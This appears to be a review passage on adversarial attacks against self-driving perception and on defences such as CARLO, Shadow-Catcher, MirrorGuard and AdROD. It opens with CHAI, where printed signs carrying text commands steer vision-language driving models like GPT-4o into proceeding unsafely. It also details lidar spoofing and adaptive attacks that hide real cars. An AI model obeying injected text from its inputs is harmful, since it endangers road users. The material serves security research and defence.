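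### Signs that give orders

Networks trained on text can read, so an attacker can also use written commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) put such commands on signs in the camera's view. One target was DriveLM, a driving program that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the scene and then has it choose an action. The researchers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL, an open model.

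Signs with written commands don't always work. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The attack therefore uses only the model's answers to search for one combination of wording and appearance that works across many images. On images not used in the search, the share of answers that matched the attacker's command rose from 2 to 82 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33 to 51 per cent with InternVL. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in some scenes.

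Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car while another robot car blocked its path. GPT-4o wrongly gave the instruction to proceed in 4 per cent of photographs without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the other car and 93 per cent with a sign to one side. In one case, its response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. The error there was in the written reasoning, whereas the Alpamayo models' reasoning usually gave the right action but their plans included too little braking.

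These percentages count commands, not collisions. The control photographs had no sign, so it's unclear how much of the effect a sign with neutral words would have produced. DriveLM acts directly on the model's written answer, while Alpamayo's path depends much less on its text, so a sign that changed Alpamayo's reasoning might change its driving less.

### Generated traffic that finds and repairs failures

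Challenger, a system from 2025, generates realistic videos in which another car cuts in, changes lane suddenly or approaches from a blind spot. According to Seyam and colleagues, it raised the collision rates of leading planners to as much as 26 times their rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes. Planners are scored for accuracy against the route that the human driver took, and the hostile cars pass close to that route, so a planner that sensibly moves away from them can score lower. Researchers can also use hostile scenes to improve a planner.

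Seyam and colleagues designed scenes around the weaknesses of one planner at a time. They first examined DiffusionDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. The planner's own detector had found the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of the collisions, compared with 93 per cent of all runs, so missed detections did not account for most of the crashes. The system can still mispredict the movements of a car it has detected, and this analysis counts that as a planning failure.

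To find dangerous manoeuvres, the researchers needed to know how a small change in the other car's steering or acceleration would affect the planner. Calculating this through a video generator would have taken far too much computation, so they copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and attached a small network that supplies it with the positions of cars and lanes instead of images. The search could then follow gradients through this substitute with little computation. It kept attacks with different timings and approach angles to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

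In a second search, the researchers looked for an escape that stayed at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. They discarded the 15 per cent of attacks for which they found none, and turned 50 of the remaining scenes into video for each planner. They then trained the planner on a mix of these videos and ordinary driving, with the escape as the correct response to each attack.

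| Training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style traffic | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Designed against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Designed against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most with scenes designed against it, and the difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive. When the researchers kept the scripted hazards but replaced the driving responses to them with calculated escape manoeuvres, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 per cent. The further drop to 19.2 per cent came from the choice of scenes.

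Open-loop tests can overstate gains in safety. Training DiffusionDrive on Challenger-style scenes cut its collision rate on Challenger's own open-loop test from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent, the lowest rate of any method, but left it no safer in closed-loop driving. The planner-specific scenes are also limited, with only one hostile vehicle each and no hostile pedestrians or cyclists. Head-on encounters remained the hardest for both planners after training.

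## Defences and how they fare against an informed attacker, from 2020

Training a driving model on adversarial scenes prepares it for the kinds of attack its developers thought of. Since 2020, researchers have also built defences that use sensor physics, randomness, mathematical proofs or alarms that flag attacks.

A defence that stops existing attacks may still be weak, because nobody designed those attacks to get past it. Suppose a car's software blurs every image before detection, and the blur wipes out the fine pattern on an adversarial poster. An attacker who knows this can include the blur in the optimisation to find a coarser pattern that survives it. Researchers call an attack designed around a specific defence an *adaptive attack*. Anyone can buy a car and study its software, so a fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, except for secrets such as random numbers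 drawn during the drive.

### Checking whether an object blocks the laser

Lidar detectors accept false cars made of very few points because real cars that are far away or partly hidden return few points too. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* found that the detectors don't check whether a car's position justifies the sparseness. The study's defence, CARLO, adds this check. It takes the cone of laser beams that runs through a detected box and computes

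g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

A solid car stops most of the beams, so g, the share of points that lie behind the detected object, is low. If 50 of 1,000 points lie behind the car, g is 0.05. If 60 spoofed points appear in front of a road that returns another 340, g is 0.85. CARLO accepts boxes with a low g and rejects those with a high one. For uncertain cases, it divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and counts how many the beams crossed without hitting anything. This second test separates real cars from false ones more cleanly but takes about 20 times as long.

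CARLO reduced the average success rate of spoofing to 5.5 per cent, and at least 99.5 per cent of the boxes it rejected were false. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack to shrink the detected box so that it held less empty space. The attack failed, but the search could only transform the spoofed points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks that this test had missed. False points 30 metres away fooled the system about as often with CARLO as without it, because the cone is narrower at that distance and contains fewer points. False points directly behind a real car also went undetected. The real car would block most of the beams, so a sparse second car behind it is plausible. A single camera can't rule it out either, since both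 positions fall in the same part of the image. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false car. This held for every detector in the simulations, including those that fuse camera and lidar data. These results use the best combination for each target, chosen in hindsight, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

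Hallyburton and colleagues also used CARLO to hide real vehicles from the car it was protecting. They placed random points behind a real vehicle, so that laser beams seemed to pass through it, and CARLO discarded the vehicle as false. With up to 200 points, this worked more than 40 per cent of the time at 50 metres. CARLO's developers had tested whether an informed attacker could get a false car past the check, but had not tested this kind of attack.

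### Shadows in the point cloud

A solid object also leaves a gap behind it where the lidar measures nothing. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects in 120 street scenes. Their program draws lines from the lidar past the outer corners of a detected box to find the shadow's edges, and calculates how far it should extend:

length = d · h / (H − h)

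Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H the lidar's. A child 1.2 metres tall and 8 metres from a lidar mounted at 1.8 metres should cast a shadow 16 metres long. The program then scores the points inside the expected shadow, giving less weight to probable measurement errors. If the shadow looks wrong, a classifier decides whether the object is false or whether someone has filled a real object's shadow with false points, as in the attack that later defeated CARLO. The program recognised abnormal shadows with more than 94 per cent accuracy.

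Hau and colleagues put the reliable range at only 10 metres. Each spoofed point replaces a real one on the same beam, so a dense enough false object creates its own shadow. Beyond 10 metres, the lidar measures so few points on the ground that 200 spoofed points are enough to create a shadow. Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's point density, and Sato and colleagues have since injected far more than 200 points.

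Neither check can reject a solid object such as a cardboard box beside the lane, because it blocks the lidar beams and casts a real shadow. If a 3D-printed object is shaped so that the detector misses it, there is no bounding box to check. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore start from the shadows and trace each one back to the obstacle that caused it, including obstacles the detector missed.

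### Looking for the mirror

Mirrors also defeat these checks, because the mirror blocks the beams and few or no points appear behind the false car. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran CARLO and a check for consistency over time on 191 false cars from real mirror recordings, and both missed every one.

Their own defence looks for the mirror. It finds large, flat, upright surfaces in each lidar scan and then any cluster of points that seems to lie behind one. If the surface is opaque, those points can't have come straight from an object. The program also checks that the cluster is dark, because the light hits the mirror twice:

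returned power = (mirror's reflectance)² × power without the mirror

A mirror that reflects 40 per cent of the laser light would leave 16 per cent. After at least four observations, normally over four scans, the program deletes the points before any detector receives them.

On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 per cent of the false car's points and wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points. In CARLA simulations, a car driven by Autoware stopped for the reflection in all 20 runs without the defence and in none of the 20 with it. When the researchers added a second car behind it with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, the second car hit the first in all five runs without the defence and in none of the five with it.

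Bouferroum and colleagues also tested informed attackers. Doubling the reflection's brightness cut the share of points removed to 82 per cent in simulation, but the car still didn't stop in any of ten runs. Placing the reflection next to a real pedestrian made the filter delete up to 7.2 per cent of the pedestrian's points, which is unlikely to hide them. However, the researchers chose these attacks themselves, as CARLO's developers had, and didn't test curved or moving mirrors. The defence also holds back points near a suspected mirror for 0.73 seconds, during which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 6 metres. Points from a real obstacle in that direction would reach the planner equally late.

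### Adversarial training

The most direct way to make a detector more robust is to train it on attacks. At each step, the developer searches for the change to an image that most increases the current model's error, labels the altered image correctly and adjusts the model to reduce that error.

For lidar, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception* tested a simpler version that added two 60-point spoofed patterns to every training scene. The spoofing success rate fell from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent against one detector and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent against another. Both detectors became more than 10 per cent worse at finding hard-to-see real cars, which, like the spoofed patterns, return few points.

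Training on attacks helps camera detectors more, but only against the attacks used in training. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector trained on attacked stop signs with the paper's own randomised defence. Except in the last row, the table shows each attack's success rate.

| Test | No defence | Trained on attacked stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers on a stop sign | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
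| SysAdv patch on a stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Rectangular patch on a person | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Fixed patch on a car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images (out of 100) | 56.2 | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Training against attacks on stop signs gave almost no protection against attacks on people, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points. A developer could add attacks on people and cars to the training, but would still have to anticipate what attackers would target next.

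Ordinary training can also make a detector easier to fool. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated laser attacks on nine recent lidar detectors. The detectors that scored best on normal data were generally better at finding cars whose points had been removed, but they also accepted more false cars. In the hardest test, CenterPoint, the least accurate of the nine, accepted 32 per cent of the false cars, while one of the most accurate accepted 54 per cent.

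Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors learn to accept spoofed cars from a common training method, which pastes recorded cars into other scenes to provide more examples. Like spoofed cars, the pasted ones often lack proper shadows. The explanation is plausible, but their main evidence is indirect. A memory module that helped the detector cope with removed points also made spoofed cars slightly more likely to fool it. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a better test.

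### Randomised detectors

AdROD tries to deny the attacker a fixed target. It produces new detectors while the car is driving, from random numbers that the attacker doesn't know. The method has four steps:

1. A small network turns the random numbers into changes to the weights of an ordinary detector. To keep this manageable, it outputs two thin matrices and multiplies them. For a layer with 512 by 512 weights, it needs to produce 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144.
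2. The same random numbers determine how to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image. Training teaches each detector to work with its own shuffle, which breaks up the pattern on a patch.
3. Ten such detectors process the frame. A patch rarely fools all of them equally, so strong disagreement about whether an object is present suggests an attack, and AdROD keeps even a weak detection at that spot.
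4. The program merges the result with the ordinary detector's output.

SysAdv, the stop-sign attack redesigned around a car's approach, succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time against AdROD when the attacker knew only the ordinary detector. Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker detectors that AdROD had generated earlier, the network that generated them, or both, but not the current random numbers. The highest success rate was 25.7 per cent. An attack that also tried to suppress disagreement between detectors did no better.

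These results are encouraging, but the informed attacks may have been too weak. The attacker averages over a few generated detectors, as in expectation over transformation, and a larger sample should represent AdROD more accurately. Yet patches optimised against ten detectors did worse than those optimised against two, and hid the sign from the *undefended* detector only 22 to 33 per cent of the time. The search evidently failed to find good patches, so a better optimiser might beat 25.7 per cent.

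In a simulated approach to a stop sign with a SysAdv patch, a car using AdROD stopped every time at speeds up to 35 kilometres an hour, while the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. The main obstacle is computing time. On a small onboard computer, running ten detectors cut the processing rate from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A second version runs them only after a tracked object has suddenly vanished for three frames. It ran at 13.9 frames a second under attack and hardly slowed the car's software otherwise, but at 40 kilometres an hour it occasionally missed the sign. AdROD doesn't address false objects.

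### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output, whatever the patch's pattern or position. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks were.

Double masking, a defence for image classifiers, covers parts of the picture. The developer chooses mask positions so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size appears, at least one mask covers it completely. The program classifies the image under every pair of masks and accepts a label only if, for at least one first mask, it gets that label with every second mask.

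If the classifier labels the clean picture "stop sign" under every pair of masks, adding a patch can't change the result. A first mask that covers the patch leaves only clean pixels, so "stop sign" passes the test. A wrong label can't pass, because for any first mask, one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The proof doesn't apply to any picture that the classifier gets wrong under at least one pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, the classifier has to label up to 666 different masked images.

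Tests on photographs usually assume a single patch that covers at most a few per cent of the image. On a road, a patch fills more of the image as the car approaches. In an image of 640 by 640 pixels, 2 per cent is a square about 90 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide reaches that size at about 8 metres, and at closer range a poster covering the sign is too large for the guarantee to apply. Even when the car is further away, a mask large enough to cover such a poster also covers the sign, leaving nothing to recognise.

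ObjectSeeker, which applies the masking idea to object detection, shows both problems. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it reduced SysAdv's success rate only from 72.8 to 65.1 per cent, and it helped least when the patch overlapped its target. It also took 96.6 times as long as an ordinary detector. At that rate, the small onboard computer would need about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 20 metres.

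A correct label is also not enough for safe driving. A guarantee for one frame doesn't cover the car's whole approach to an object, and the planner may not brake for the object even if it is detected. When an end-to-end model outputs a path, many paths are acceptable, so there is no single correct answer that every masked image should produce.

### Detecting an attack during the drive

A system can raise an alarm when it is under attack instead of trying to give the right answer. *AD²* tests this on three simulated attacks on a car's cameras. The first uses sound to disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second makes small pixel changes that cause detectors to report objects that aren't there. The third uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the image.

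The researchers measured the damage by running two end-to-end driving programs on a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
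| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects in every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Strong interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Continuous blur ruined both programs' driving. The other results are too erratic to rank the attacks, since some programs did better under attack than without one. The scores look like single runs on one route, where the timing of one collision greatly affects the score.

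The detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set with the previous one, because an attack tends to disturb the agreement between neighbouring cameras or successive frames. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and two other modules detect mismatches across cameras and over time. The detector made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a different route, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

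The detector was tested on the same three attacks it had trained on, which made the test easier. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. They argue that shaping sound or radio interference precisely enough to evade it would be difficult. The argument is reasonable for those two attacks, but not for the ghost objects, because there the attacker already controls individual pixels.

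### What a false alarm costs

Even a very accurate detector raises frequent false alarms, because a car processes so many frames. At 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour. With no false alarms among the 1,780 normal samples in the *AD²* test, the true rate could still be about one in 600 frames, or 60 an hour.

Real attacks are presumably rare. If a car met one every 1,000 hours and always detected it, the detector would raise 3,600 false alarms for each real attack. Waiting for several alarms in a row may not help much, because fog or a low sun can confuse a detector for many consecutive frames. Comparing sensors has the same weakness. Yahia and colleagues point out that a camera often fails to confirm a lidar detection for harmless reasons, such as darkness or an obstructed view.

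A defence's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as its accuracy. *AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller that could park the car safely, but leaves this to future work. A car that stopped at every alarm would brake needlessly several times an hour, and an attacker could stop it by triggering the alarm. AdROD's second version responds to a suspicious disappearance by running more detectors, so a false alarm only uses extra computing time. CARLO deletes the suspicious object, which is much more dangerous if the object is real.

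### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, links a vehicle's approval to how its manufacturer manages cybersecurity. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its countermeasures and monitor for attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors.

The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers identify possible attacks on a vehicle, rate each by its feasibility and the harm it could do, and decide how to deal with it. An attack using a mirror or a traffic cone would rate as far more feasible than one using a laser that has to follow a moving car. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with safety more than security, and covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors or poor performance in a vehicle's AI components.

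All three documents regulate the process and leave the technical tests largely to the manufacturer. None sets a maximum success rate for adversarial patches or spoofed obstacles, so the manufacturer's risk assessment largely determines whether anyone tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.
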